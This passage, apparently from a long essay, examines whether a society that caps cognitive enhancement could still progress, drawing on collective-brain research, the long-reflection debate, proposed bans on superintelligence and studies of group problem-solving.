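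A researcher who lives indefinitely is more likely to run short of working memory than of time. The usual way around this is compression. A student first learning about derivatives has to think about ratios over shrinking intervals. Later she treats the derivative as a single object, which frees working memory for other things. Mathematics consists largely of such compressions, each built on earlier ones, and a society of capped minds could keep inventing them. It would still struggle with truths that are hard to compress, but nobody knows how many there are or whether any matter much.

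Some problems are too hard for any mind. Deutsch concedes that many cases of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. Sixty cities allow about 7 × 10⁷⁹ routes. Mathematicians have found shortcuts, but no known shortcut works quickly for every large case. Such problems don't count against a ceiling, because a superintelligence would get stuck on them too. The case against a ceiling has to rest on problems that a larger mind could solve and a capped society could not.

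Patel says that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a literacy survey, unable to do things like total a bank deposit slip, and asks Deutsch whether such people could come to understand quantum computing. Deutsch answers that nearly all of them could, because the differences between people lie in language, culture and what they want to learn. Patel doubts this, and cites the similar IQ scores of identical twins who grew up apart. Supporters of the ceiling don't have to settle the dispute, since it allows everyone to rise to the level of the ablest. But even on Deutsch's account, a person can be held back for a lifetime by lacking the right ideas, and a whole society could lack them too.

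### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that innovations emerge from many people learning from one another, so their account does not require each person to be a universal explainer. They say an innovation does not depend on a particular genius, just as a thought does not depend on a particular neuron. They call a society that works this way a collective brain. Its members copy useful knowledge from one another, often without knowing why it works, and pass on more than any one of them could recreate in a lifetime.

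New ideas enter the collective brain in three main ways.

- **Serendipity.** Charles Goodyear discovered how to harden rubber when some of it touched a hot stove. He recognised what he had found because he already knew about the rubber industry's problems.
- **Recombination.** Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace discovered natural selection independently. Both had read Thomas Malthus on population and both had travelled among islands with diverse wildlife.
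- **Incremental improvement.** At least 22 people had invented incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan produced commercially successful ones.

Muthukrishna and Henrich acknowledge that they rely on examples because nobody has systematically measured how much each source contributes. The examples also don't rule out a role for talent, since many people read Malthus without discovering natural selection.

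In LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), Muthukrishna says that for an innovator "it's better to be social rather than smart". He is comparing people within the ordinary human range, where exposure to unusual ideas may well matter more than ability. His comparison is little evidence about a mind far outside that range.

Henrich's earlier model, on which the hypothesis draws, shows how numbers could help. In each generation, *N* learners copy the most skilled person they can find. Copying is imperfect, so the typical learner falls short of her by an amount α. The results vary by an amount β, and occasionally a learner does better than the person she copied. If the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, the skill of the best person changes on average by

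β(ln *N* + 0.577) − α

per generation. When this is negative, the population gradually loses the skill. With β set at 1, a thousand learners can make up for a typical loss of 7.5, a million for 14.4 and a billion for 21.3. The population has to grow a millionfold to make up for not quite three times the loss.

Complex skills are harder to copy, so α is larger for them. A population of a given size can therefore sustain skills only up to a certain level of complexity, unless it finds better ways to teach. Writing and printing were two such improvements.

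The Gumbel curve has no upper end, so in the model some learner can always do slightly better than the best person before her. If there is a level of skill that no capped mind can exceed, progress stops there, however large the population. The model explains how a larger population could speed up progress, but it assumes that capped minds can keep improving without limit, which supporters of a permanent ceiling need to show.

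### Evidence from islands and experiments

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd studied the effect of population size in ten fisher-farmer societies in Oceania. Muthukrishna and Henrich report that societies with larger populations and more contact with other islands tended to have more tools and more complex ones. They also cite research on cities, where the number of patents grows faster than the population. However, ten societies is a small sample, and cities attract inventive people as well as producing them.

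Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the effect of group size in a 2013 experiment, described in Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. They divided 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a short video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then tried to draw one in a computer game over fifteen rounds. Larger groups improved their designs more often, according to Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures*, and improvements spread quickly because players copied whatever worked. But Andersson and Read reanalysed the same data in *Group size and cultural complexity* (2014) and concluded that the larger groups had performed worse.

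In another experiment, Muthukrishna and colleagues began with a generation of experts and found that skill declined faster, and to a lower level, when later participants had fewer people to learn from. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports the opposite pattern in an experiment with paper planes, which flew further over the generations when each participant could learn from one predecessor, but not when they could learn from two or four. An exploratory analysis suggested that the extra examples had overwhelmed participants' working memory. If that is right, limits on individual ability can prevent a group from using what its members already know. A capped society would have to organise its knowledge so that nobody needed to take in too much at once.

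Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) make the broadest challenge in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They point out that Henrich's result depends on learners copying the most skilled person available. The result disappears if people copy their parents or the most common behaviour, and parents seem to be the main teachers in small-scale societies.

They also dispute the case Henrich built his model to explain. He had argued that Tasmanians lost complex skills after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia. Vaesen and colleagues reply that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. These were easy to make, and Tasmanians kept making seaworthy canoes, woven baskets and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make.

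Vaesen and colleagues then count eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause of complex technology. Only two, including Kline and Boyd's, found that population mattered. Four found a link only with environmental risk, such as the danger that food will run out. Even the two positive results might reflect specialisation, since people in larger societies tend to divide up their work.

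The evidence from farming societies is stronger. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* examined forty small-scale groups and found that population size accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in how many tools they had and 39 per cent of the variation in the total number of tool parts. Differences in environmental risk did not explain the result. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* notes that the hypothesis might predict better in food-producing societies than among hunter-gatherers.

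This dispute matters less for the ceiling than for archaeology. Large societies may have better technology because they contain more specialists, and a cap on each mind doesn't limit the number of specialists. Vaesen and colleagues also observe that people can make up for a shortage of gifted learners by practising more, and someone who lives indefinitely can practise for centuries. Still, the mixed results make it risky to extrapolate from village toolkits to a billion researchers.

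Population size may not be the most important part of the collective brain. Deutsch thinks it has never been the biggest factor in progress, and contrasts ancient Athens with the rest of the world at the time. He thinks people's brains were already adequate during hundreds of thousands of years of near stasis, and blames the stasis on traditions that trained children never to want anything new. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart*, similarly credit political, legal and scientific institutions with turning mobs into wise crowds. A capped society therefore needs to protect criticism and dissent, which may be difficult for a government that already monitors what people do to their minds.

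### Ten trillion researcher-years

Digital copying would make knowledge much easier to pass on. A medical student spends years learning part of what her teachers know, but a copy of a digital doctor immediately knows everything the original knows. In Henrich's model, α, the average loss of skill in copying, falls to zero for any skill that a society can copy this way, so even a small population can keep it.

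Copying also supplies workers. If one researcher copies herself and every copy does the same, there are more than a billion of them after thirty rounds. Deutsch points out that each running copy needs hardware, so the society would have to build and power a great many computers. Suppose it does, and a billion capped researchers work for 10,000 years:

10⁹ researchers × 10⁴ years = 10¹³ researcher-years

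That is ten trillion researcher-years. Assuming the world has about nine million researchers today, they would need about 1.1 million years to do as much work. The digital society would do as much research each year as today's researchers would do in 111 years.

This comparison would mean little unless the researchers differed. A billion copies of one physicist share her habits and blind spots, at least at first, and may all make the same mistake. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists diversity among the three main influences on innovation. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite a study of 68 countries in which those with more varied values and beliefs were more innovative, and another that associates younger managers with more original inventions. A society of immortals would have to copy many different people and keep raising new ones.

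Even with enough variety, the number of researcher-years is a better guide to how fast a society progresses than to how far it can get. A million years of progress produces about 1,330 units of knowledge on the slowing curve from the start of this report, but only 200 on the levelling curve. The amount of work is the same in both cases, and the calculation doesn't show which curve describes the society.

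A rough model of recombination shows how quickly even this much labour can become insufficient. Suppose the society has a million separate ideas, a discovery means combining the right ones, and a researcher can check one combination a minute for 2,000 hours a year. A billion researchers would then need the following times to check every combination.

| Ideas in each combination | Time to check them all |
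|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 days |
| 3 | 1,400 years |
| 4 | 350 million years |
| 5 | 70 trillion years |

The last figure is about five thousand times the present age of the universe. A society that searched blindly could in principle make a discovery that combines five ideas, but it probably never would. A workforce a thousand times larger would still not get through the combinations of five in the time the original workforce took to get through the combinations of four.

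Researchers have hunches about which ideas belong together, so they don't have to try every combination. They can also turn a successful combination into a single new idea and combine that with others. But having good hunches is a large part of what people mean by intelligence, so a smarter mind might find in an afternoon a combination that a billion capped researchers would miss for millions of years.

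The model also includes only ideas that the society already has or can build from existing ones. If an explanation requires a concept that no capped mind can form, the search will never find it. Deutsch thinks there are no such concepts, McGinn thinks there probably are, and adding researchers does not settle who is right.

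## The view that growth should wait until humanity has reflected longer

A society that adopts a permanent ceiling is betting that capped minds can discover everything worth knowing. A temporary ceiling lets it delay that bet while people work out what they would want greater minds for. The best-known plan of this kind is the long reflection.

### Ten thousand years of discussion

Toby Ord treats the long reflection as the second of three stages in human history. Felix Stocker's essay *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* describes the first stage, the Precipice, as a time of constant danger that began in 1945. Ord puts the chance of catastrophe this century at one in six. If humanity survives and reaches existential security, it can take its time to think in the second stage. In the third, it acts on its conclusions, perhaps by settling other star systems.

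In an interview that Stocker quotes, the philosopher William MacAskill, who developed the idea alongside Ord, imagines perhaps ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is of value and holding off from space in the meantime. That is a hundred trillion person-years, or ten times the labour of a billion capped researchers over the same period. MacAskill thinks the time is trivial for a species that may last billions of years, and that the effort is necessary because people have so often been confident and wrong about ethics. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery even though he was brilliant and morally serious.

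MacAskill expects these people to have "vast intelligence compared to what we have now", and some of them to be intellectually augmented, which is hard to reconcile with a strict ceiling. Ord's version fits one better. In comments under *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he says he pictured the reflection taking place before superintelligence, and he thinks MacAskill did too. He prefers this partly because nobody has to risk building superintelligence. He says that in an ideally managed world, people would instead develop many narrower and safer tools, such as Wikipedia, theorem provers and the mathematical software Mathematica.

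Ideally, Ord would like the reflection to last thousands of years. He has calculated that humanity could wait millions of years at most before losing an appreciable fraction of its possible future. Science would continue during the wait, because people need to know what is physically achievable and which routes involve irreversible steps. They would delay a technology that might pose an existential risk until they were sure the risk was low, found a safer version, or learned that the risk was unavoidable. They could then adopt whatever they judged worth having.

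Ord expects that a process of reflection with more people and fewer traps would eventually reach the right answers. He is confident because humanity made moral progress even when very few people were free to think about ethics and those few were often cut off from one another. His view assumes that humans are able to find the right answers. If Bostrom is correct that some values are beyond human reach, a society that capped cognitive growth could reflect for a million years without finding them.

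A temporary ceiling can withstand that objection, because the people under it only have to judge well when to lift it, not discover every value. But even that may be difficult, since the best reasons for enhancement might be goods that no capped mind can appreciate. People could then be well informed, reflect carefully, and still decide to keep the ceiling.

### Flaws that intelligence may not fix

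Wei Dai doubts that humanity's main problem is a lack of time to think. He proposed *The Long (Self-)Correction* as an alternative to both the long reflection and a pause in AI development. People who want a pause presumably hope to make later AI safer, but Dai thinks the deeper problem is that humans themselves are unsafe. He says they cannot be trusted to build powerful AIs, oversee them or supply the values that AIs should follow. He says the same of other extremely powerful technologies, which would presumably include radical enhancement.

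Dai lists eight flaws.

1. People have no workable moral theory, since the main candidates all have serious problems.
2. They are bad at philosophy and at long-term strategy.
3. They do not realise how bad they are at these things.
4. Human morality is in practice a kind of status game, and in most places it discourages careful philosophy and strategy.
5. Power and rank are a large part of what motivates people, but those who plan for the long-term future hardly ever discuss this.
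6. Flattery, hero worship and plausible-sounding arguments easily lead people astray.
7. People do not understand what philosophy is, so they do not know how to get better at it.
8. They underestimate how flawed they are, and so put too much faith in partial solutions.

Dai says he chose flaws that seem hard to fix even with AI assistance or enhanced intelligence. He does not argue this for each flaw, and the claim is more convincing for some than for others. If everyone became twice as clever, people would still compete for a limited number of places in the top tenth of society, and they would be better at competing. Greater intelligence would also help manipulators as well as the people they try to fool. The claim is less convincing for moral theory and philosophy. Bostrom expects greater intelligence to help in exactly these subjects, and Dai's post gives no particular reason to think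 otherwise.

One commenter objects that a society may have good reason to give philosophers low status, because additional practical work achieves more than additional theorising. Dai cites the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX as an example of people overrating their philosophical and strategic competence, but the commenter thinks it was mostly fraud and bad incentives. The commenter thinks the most important flaw is that humans are bad at coordinating on a large scale, which Dai mentions only in a parenthesis. That would be a problem for anyone who wants a ceiling, since a worldwide ban on enhancement would require a great deal of coordination.

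Ord replied that he agrees with Dai so strongly that he considers their proposals parts of the same thing. But Ord holds that security has to come first, and Dai doubts that it can. Even if every other danger disappeared, people with these flaws might drift into values they could never escape, or declare the work finished too early out of shared overconfidence. He thinks either could permanently destroy humanity's potential, so humanity would become secure only once the correction was largely complete.

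Ord concedes that there may be traps along the way and that his ordering is a simplification. He expects the traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. He would also rather not give the process a formal structure, since philosophy has made progress without one.

A ceiling, however, is a formal structure that officials would have to enforce from the first day of the reflection by measuring minds and punishing offenders. If Dai is right, those officials would have all eight flaws. The loose and messy discussion Ord describes would have to take place under this strict rule for thousands of years.

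### The power to harm and the will to do good

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu gave an earlier reason to wait in a 2008 paper on the perils of cognitive enhancement. As Carter and Gordon explain in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu argue that a small minority of people want to cause mass destruction, and that this is much easier than doing enough good to make up for it. Cognitive enhancement would speed up the growth of scientific knowledge and so give this minority better weapons. It would not make them kinder, because people can know what is right and still not do it.

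Persson and Savulescu conclude that society should pursue cognitive enhancement only if it also pursues moral enhancement, by which they mean treatments that strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

Some invented numbers show how the danger grows. Suppose one person in a million would destroy civilisation if given the means. In a population of eight billion, that is 8,000 people. If one person in ten million has the means, and ability is unrelated to malice, the expected number of people with both the means and the will is 0.0008. If enhancement gives the means to one person in ten thousand, the expected number rises to 0.8.

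The argument is about how much a whole population knows and can do, so it supports stricter limits than a ceiling at the human maximum. Such a ceiling lets everyone rise to the level of the best scientists, which would also greatly increase the number of highly capable terrorists. In a digital society, a single terrorist could also make ten thousand copies of himself.

The philosopher John Harris has questioned the claim that doing harm is easier than doing good, citing the eradication of smallpox as a counterexample. Carter and Gordon object that cognitive and moral enhancement are not separate enough for society to forbid one while requiring the other. They say that cognitive enhancement, properly understood, aims at wisdom as well as knowledge, and that wisdom is partly a moral good. Their example is Derek, who memorises sports statistics while his relationships fall apart, and whose intellectual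 life is defective. They may be right about what a mind needs to flourish, but a security ceiling limits problem-solving ability, and a ruthless person can have plenty of that without being wise.

In 2010 the bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton replied to Persson and Savulescu that scientists face a dilemma. Continuing research into enhancement adds to the knowledge that could destroy humanity, but stopping it removes any hope of the great moral progress that would save us, because moral enhancement itself depends on scientific advances. Gordon and Ragonese point out in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that Persson and Savulescu admit this dependence. In their 2011 answer to Fenton, Persson and Savulescu defended giving special weight to even slight risks of a major catastrophe, which supports caution but does not bring moral enhancement closer.

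Scientists under a cognitive ceiling might still develop moral enhancement, but later, and humanity would remain in danger in the meantime. If the work took four times as long, the ceiling would make humanity safer overall only if it cut the yearly risk of catastrophe to less than about a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

Gordon and Ragonese suggest that regulators first allow cognitive enhancement only for researchers who are trying to develop safe and effective moral enhancement. Once those researchers succeeded, anyone else who wanted cognitive enhancement would have to accept moral enhancement first. This seems reasonable for drugs that improve memory or concentration. But with radical enhancement, it would put the most powerful minds in charge of redesigning everyone else's morals, which is close to what a security ceiling is meant to prevent.

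### A few years with superintelligence

The blog essay *For A Deep Reflection* goes further and would have superintelligence do much of the thinking. Drawing on an argument by colleagues at Forethought, its author suggests that once AI can automate intellectual work, a few years of AI-assisted reflection might achieve more than humans could in a thousand. The essay recommends waiting for this reflection before settling the universe. If people had gone to the stars a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and if they went today, they might take factory farming.

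Even well-meaning people could lose nearly everything by acting on the wrong moral theory. The essay contrasts two theories of how to value a population, and invented numbers can illustrate the difference. One possible world has a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each, and another has ten billion people with a welfare of 50 each.

| Theory | A trillion people at 1 | Ten billion people at 50 |
|---|---|---|
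| Totalism (add up everyone's welfare) | 1 trillion | 500 billion |
| Critical level of 5 (add up how far each person is above or below 5) | −4 trillion | 450 billion |

A totalist would choose the larger population, which the critical-level theorist thinks is far worse than an empty universe.

Ord could accept all of this. He and the essay both favor delaying irreversible choices, but they disagree about whether creating superintelligence is one. Ord thinks it is, so on his view a temporary ceiling protects humanity's time to reflect. The essay treats superintelligence as the best available adviser for that reflection, so a ceiling would block the reflection or make a few years of work take a thousand.

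The essay mostly assumes that the adviser would be trustworthy. The flaws Dai describes make this a serious problem, because people who are easy to manipulate may not be able to tell a wise adviser from a persuasive one. Stocker had already considered a similar shortcut, in which an enormous computer finishes the reflection in days. He objected that people would first have to build the computer, and could make irreversible mistakes while doing so. But Ord's version is possible only if the world can refrain from building superintelligence. If somebody is going to build it anyway, using it to think carefully before settling the galaxy is better than not doing so.

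A commenter on the essay worries that long chains of reasoning, in ethics as much as anywhere else, go wrong unless people test them against the world. If each step of an argument is 99 per cent reliable, an argument of 100 steps has about a 37 per cent chance of containing no mistake. The commenter would therefore reflect and expand at the same time. The same worry is also a reason to prefer slow reflection to fast, because a superintelligence could get through a thousand years of argument in an afternoon, before anyone had lived under the institutions it recommended.

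### Whether anyone could wait that long

*Long Reflection Reading List* (Aldred, 2024) includes among its criticisms a post by the economist Robin Hanson titled "'Long Reflection' Is Crazy Bad Idea". Hanson argues that many small choices normally add up to irreversible change over decades. Holding back such change for centuries would take something like a strong world government, which he thinks would be more dangerous than the changes themselves.

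In his comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord says that neither he nor MacAskill ever proposed to ban all new technologies and choices until the reflection was over, and he calls that reading a straw man. He says they would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading humanity throughout the galaxy. A ceiling on cognitive growth that restricted nothing else would fit this narrower proposal fairly well.

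Ord's answer greatly reduces the policing needed, but somebody would still have to do it. An enhanced mind might run on any sufficiently large computer, so inspectors would need access to all such computers. Ord's answer also leaves part of Hanson's point about small choices unanswered, because many slight improvements to memory and attention could add up to a radical change that no one decided on.

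Stocker argues that before people could begin the reflection, they would have to make many of the decisions they meant to reflect on. To end the risk of nuclear war, for example, they might need a world government or a single dominant power, and whether to have one is the kind of question the reflection was supposed to consider. A ceiling on cognitive growth raises the same problem, because people would have to adopt it before they had reflected, and it would shape the whole reflection.

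He also asks why 500 generations would give up opportunities for the sake of people further from them in time than they are from the builders of the pyramids. Longer lives would help, since most participants could then expect to see the end of the reflection. Digital persons who live indefinitely already have this advantage. But Stocker notes that extending human lives that much is another momentous choice the reflection would have to examine.

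His most serious objection is that waiting may be unstable. The first group to leave for the stars, or to enhance itself, might gain so much that breaking the agreement would be in its interest. People who expect somebody to break it eventually also have less reason to keep it themselves. If the chance that someone succeeds is one in a thousand each year, the agreement has about a 0.005 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. If the yearly chance is one in ten thousand, it has a 37 per cent chance of lasting that long, and a 90 per cent chance requires a yearly figure of about one in 95,000. Stocker thinks only authoritarian institutions could prevent people from breaking the agreement. A shorter reflection would need much less protection, since an agreement with a yearly risk of one in ten thousand has a 99 per cent chance of lasting a century.

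Stocker doubts that longer reflection would lead to a single answer. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he thinks good ways of life can be incompatible. No state, for example, could fully combine the broad political participation Athens offered its citizens with Sparta's discipline and military service. This weakens the hope for one ideal future, but people who never agree on the best future could still agree to rule out slavery or factory farming.

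Stocker's comparison with Aristotle is more worrying for a capped society. Aristotle defended slavery in a society that depended on it, and philosophers in the long reflection might defend whatever their society depended on. After a thousand years of safety under a ceiling, they might find it very hard to take seriously the idea that the ceiling was a mistake.

### Proposals to ban or delay superintelligence

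Several current proposals would work as ceilings on machines, though they are not aimed at people who enhance their own minds. An October 2025 open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* mentions signatories as different as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to Barack Obama.

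ControlAI, a non-profit run by Andrea Miotti, drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British Parliament on 8 September 2026. Its stated purpose is to "achieve and maintain" effective prevention, which sounds more like a lasting ban than a pause. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, circumvent or displace the relevant human authorities. It also covers "precursors", the resources that could contribute to such a system.

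Because this definition is based on danger rather than intelligence, nobody has to guess in advance how intelligent a machine can safely be. If the authorities became better at defending themselves, more capable machines would become legal. But regulators might not discover that a system was dangerous until somebody had built it, which is presumably why the bill covers precursors.

The American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* dates its introduction to 3 September 2026, and the sponsors presented it publicly on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency wrote safety rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison.

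The sponsors have described this ceiling in two ways. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports a definition that includes only systems that exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also include any system capable of disempowering humanity. If the law counted a digital person of ordinary intelligence as an AI system, she would be illegal under the summary's wording but probably not under the definition Common Dreams reports.

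Neither bill is likely to pass soon. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the American bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and Common Dreams quotes President Trump as saying, "We will only encourage superintelligence." In Britain, Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the government to support Sobel's bill, but the government called a ban the wrong approach. Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that ministers are considering narrower measures. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* says the bill is due for its second reading on 13 November 2026 and will probably get little further.

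British politicians have since moved towards stricter regulation, but not a ban. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that a Commons committee wants a regulator with the power to pause high-risk training. Such a regulator could impose a temporary ceiling on a particular system without Parliament having to define superintelligence.

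The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, recommends delaying superintelligence. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes how the American and Chinese governments could postpone it from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, the two countries agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and several companies increase the abilities of their systems gradually and openly. This amounts to a ceiling that rises over time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, says that society would have more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence brings. Ten years might be enough to improve safety techniques, but it is very short by the standards of the long reflection and hardly enough to settle what humanity should value. Miotti rejects merely slowing down because he thinks superintelligence would be just as deadly when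 it arrived.

Opponents say that a ban would forfeit scientific benefits. An article in the magazine Persuasion, replying to Miotti, argues that AI capable of designing a deadly virus could also help develop vaccines against it, perhaps even a universal one. It adds that advanced AI might help avert other threats, such as asteroid strikes, climate change and mass starvation. The British government also hopes for scientific benefits. In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that AI could "accelerate breakthroughs in science and medicine".

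Miotti answers that his proposal prohibits only superintelligence and lets other AI development continue, so a less capable system could still design any vaccine within its abilities. The American bill is more exposed to the objection, since it would also pause advanced systems below the threshold. AI Futures Project evidently expects very large gains before superintelligence arrives. A reader's comment under its *AI 2040* quotes a footnote in which world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70 per cent a year, despite severe limits on AI progress. The figure comes from the group's own economic model and is a guess about an unprecedented situation, but progress clearly continues in the scenario.

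The Persuasion article also claims that runaway self-improvement is impossible, because nearly all real processes reach a point where they can't improve further. If AI levels off not far above human ability, a ban would prevent less danger than Miotti fears, and science would lose less from it than the article suggests.

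## Can numbers and organisation replace individual ability?

How much science would lose under a ceiling depends partly on whether many people of limited ability can do together what one much abler person could do alone. Where a discovery is only unlikely, they can. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

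If ten million people each make one independent attempt with a one-in-a-million chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 0.99995. Someone working alone would probably be wasting her time, but a society of ten million would almost certainly find the answer. If each person's chance is zero, the probability remains zero however many people try.

More people can therefore make up for a ceiling that makes discoveries rare, but not for one that makes them impossible. A society under a ceiling could not easily tell which kind it had. After ten million failures in a row, its statisticians could be fairly sure that the chance of success per attempt was below about one in three million, but one of the next billion attempts might still succeed.

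The attempts also have to be independent. Copies of one researcher, who share her blind spots, may in effect be making a single attempt.

Somebody also has to recognise the right answer. Suppose the ten million attempts include about ten real solutions, and the people checking them wrongly approve one failure in ten thousand. They will approve about a thousand false solutions along with the ten real ones, so 99 per cent of what they approve will be wrong. Mathematicians can mostly avoid this, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. In philosophy, judging whether someone has solved the problem of free will may be nearly as hard as solving it, so extra attempts help less.

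### Tasks that people can share

In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks by how the members' efforts combine. In an additive task, such as shovelling snow, the group's output is the sum of what its members do. In a best-member task, such as answering a riddle, the group does as well as its ablest member. In a weakest-member task, such as climbing a mountain roped together, it does only as well as its least able member. Steiner added that groups usually achieve less than they could because of poor coordination and low motivation.

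A sky survey is an additive task because a thousand astronomers can each map a strip. A capped society with enough telescopes would do this very well.

A group's ability to form a new concept depends on its most able member, because one person has to put the ideas together, even if others supply them. As in Henrich's model, a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional. But once everyone has reached the cognitive ceiling, adding people brings only more attempts and more variety.

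A proof combines two of Steiner's task types. Finding the main idea is a best-member task, while getting every step right is a weakest-member task, because one false step can ruin the argument. Having more people helps greatly with the steps. In the earlier example, a 100-step argument with each step 99 per cent reliable had about a 37 per cent chance of containing no mistakes. A reader who catches nine in ten of the mistakes raises this to about 90 per cent, and an equally good second reader, working independently, raises it to 99 per cent.

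Success on best-member tasks also depends on the others listening to the best member. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin found that one person with the right answer usually convinces her group when the problem is mathematical. With vocabulary or general knowledge, where she can't demonstrate that she is right, she tends to need at least one ally. Even in a society of a billion, a lone thinker might fail to persuade others of a correct idea that is hard to demonstrate.

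### When majorities are right

The Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known argument that groups can judge better than individuals in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter is independently right 55 per cent of the time, only slightly better than chance, a majority of 11 voters is right 63 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 is right 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

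The same arithmetic makes larger groups less reliable when each member is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of the 1,001 voters is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right less than 0.1 per cent of the time. A vote in 1500 on whether the Earth moves would have gone the wrong way, and adding voters would only have made the wrong result more certain. People are most likely to do worse than chance on questions at the edge of what they can understand, since the true answer may depend on considerations that few of them can follow.

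Shared mistakes can limit a majority's accuracy even when the average voter is right more often than not. Suppose each voter has a 60 per cent chance of being right on nine questions in ten, but only a 10 per cent chance on the tenth, which is a trick question. Each voter is still right 55 per cent of the time on average. A majority of 1,001 voters will get nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the trick questions wrong, so it will be right about 90 per cent of the time, and adding voters will not improve on that. A society of copies would be especially prone to shared mistakes.

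Voting also only chooses among answers that somebody has already proposed. Condorcet's theorem is useful for recognising a discovery, but not for making one.

### Diversity and ability

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page examined how groups search for solutions. In one of their computer models, the possible solutions lie around a circle and each has a value. A problem solver tries a few fixed jumps forward, moves whenever one leads to a better solution, and stops when none does. The next member of the group then continues from there. The group finishes when no member can improve on the current solution.

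Hong and Page ranked the solvers by how well they did alone, then compared a team of the best with a team chosen at random. The random team usually won. University of Michigan's *Diverse groups find better solutions to problems, U-M researcher says* reports this result for groups of 10, 20 and 40. In University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, Page says this is because the best solvers tend to approach a problem in similar ways, so they get stuck in the same places. He uses "diversity" to mean differences in how people represent a problem and search for an answer, not necessarily differences in race, gender or age.

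Suppose there are ten problems. Ann and Beth can each solve the first seven, and Carl can solve only the last six. Ann and Beth are the two best individuals, but together they solve only seven problems, whereas Ann and Carl solve all ten. In *Making the Difference*, Page makes the stronger claim that a combination of tools can achieve more than the sum of what each achieves separately. Carl might finish a problem that Ann can only half solve, even if he could never have started it. If so, a group can find solutions that none of its members could find alone, which is what supporters of a permanent ceiling hope for.

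Hong and Page also proved a theorem to support the result. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson calls their arguments "fundamentally flawed" and an example of the misuse of mathematics in the social sciences. The theorem draws its solvers from a limited number of types, and the same type can turn up many times. In a large enough pool, the top performers are all copies of the single best type, so they all get stuck at the same point, while a big enough random group includes someone who can carry on. On Thompson's reading, the theorem compares a group of clones with a group that contains nearly every type, so it is unsurprising that the random group does better.

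This is a serious objection to using the theorem to decide whom a university should admit, because the best applicants are not clones. But a digital society might be able to copy its best workers. If a government filled its laboratories with a billion copies of its best physicist, it would have the kind of team that loses in the theorem.

The theorem also assumes, more importantly here, that wherever the group gets stuck short of the best solution, someone in the population can improve on its position. In other words, it assumes that no obstacle stops everybody, which McGinn doubts is true of human minds. Using the theorem to show that capped minds have unlimited reach would therefore be circular.

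Samuli Reijula and Jaakko Kuorikoski replicated the computer models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and concluded that the models are inadequate for weighing diversity against ability. They write that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models provide no reliable evidence of when it does.

### Whether groups have an intelligence of their own

Experiments with real groups have their own problems. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues reported in *Science* on 699 people who worked in groups of two to five on puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations. Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on the others. In the first of two studies, a single factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation between groups, much as general intelligence accounts for a good part of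 the variation between individuals.

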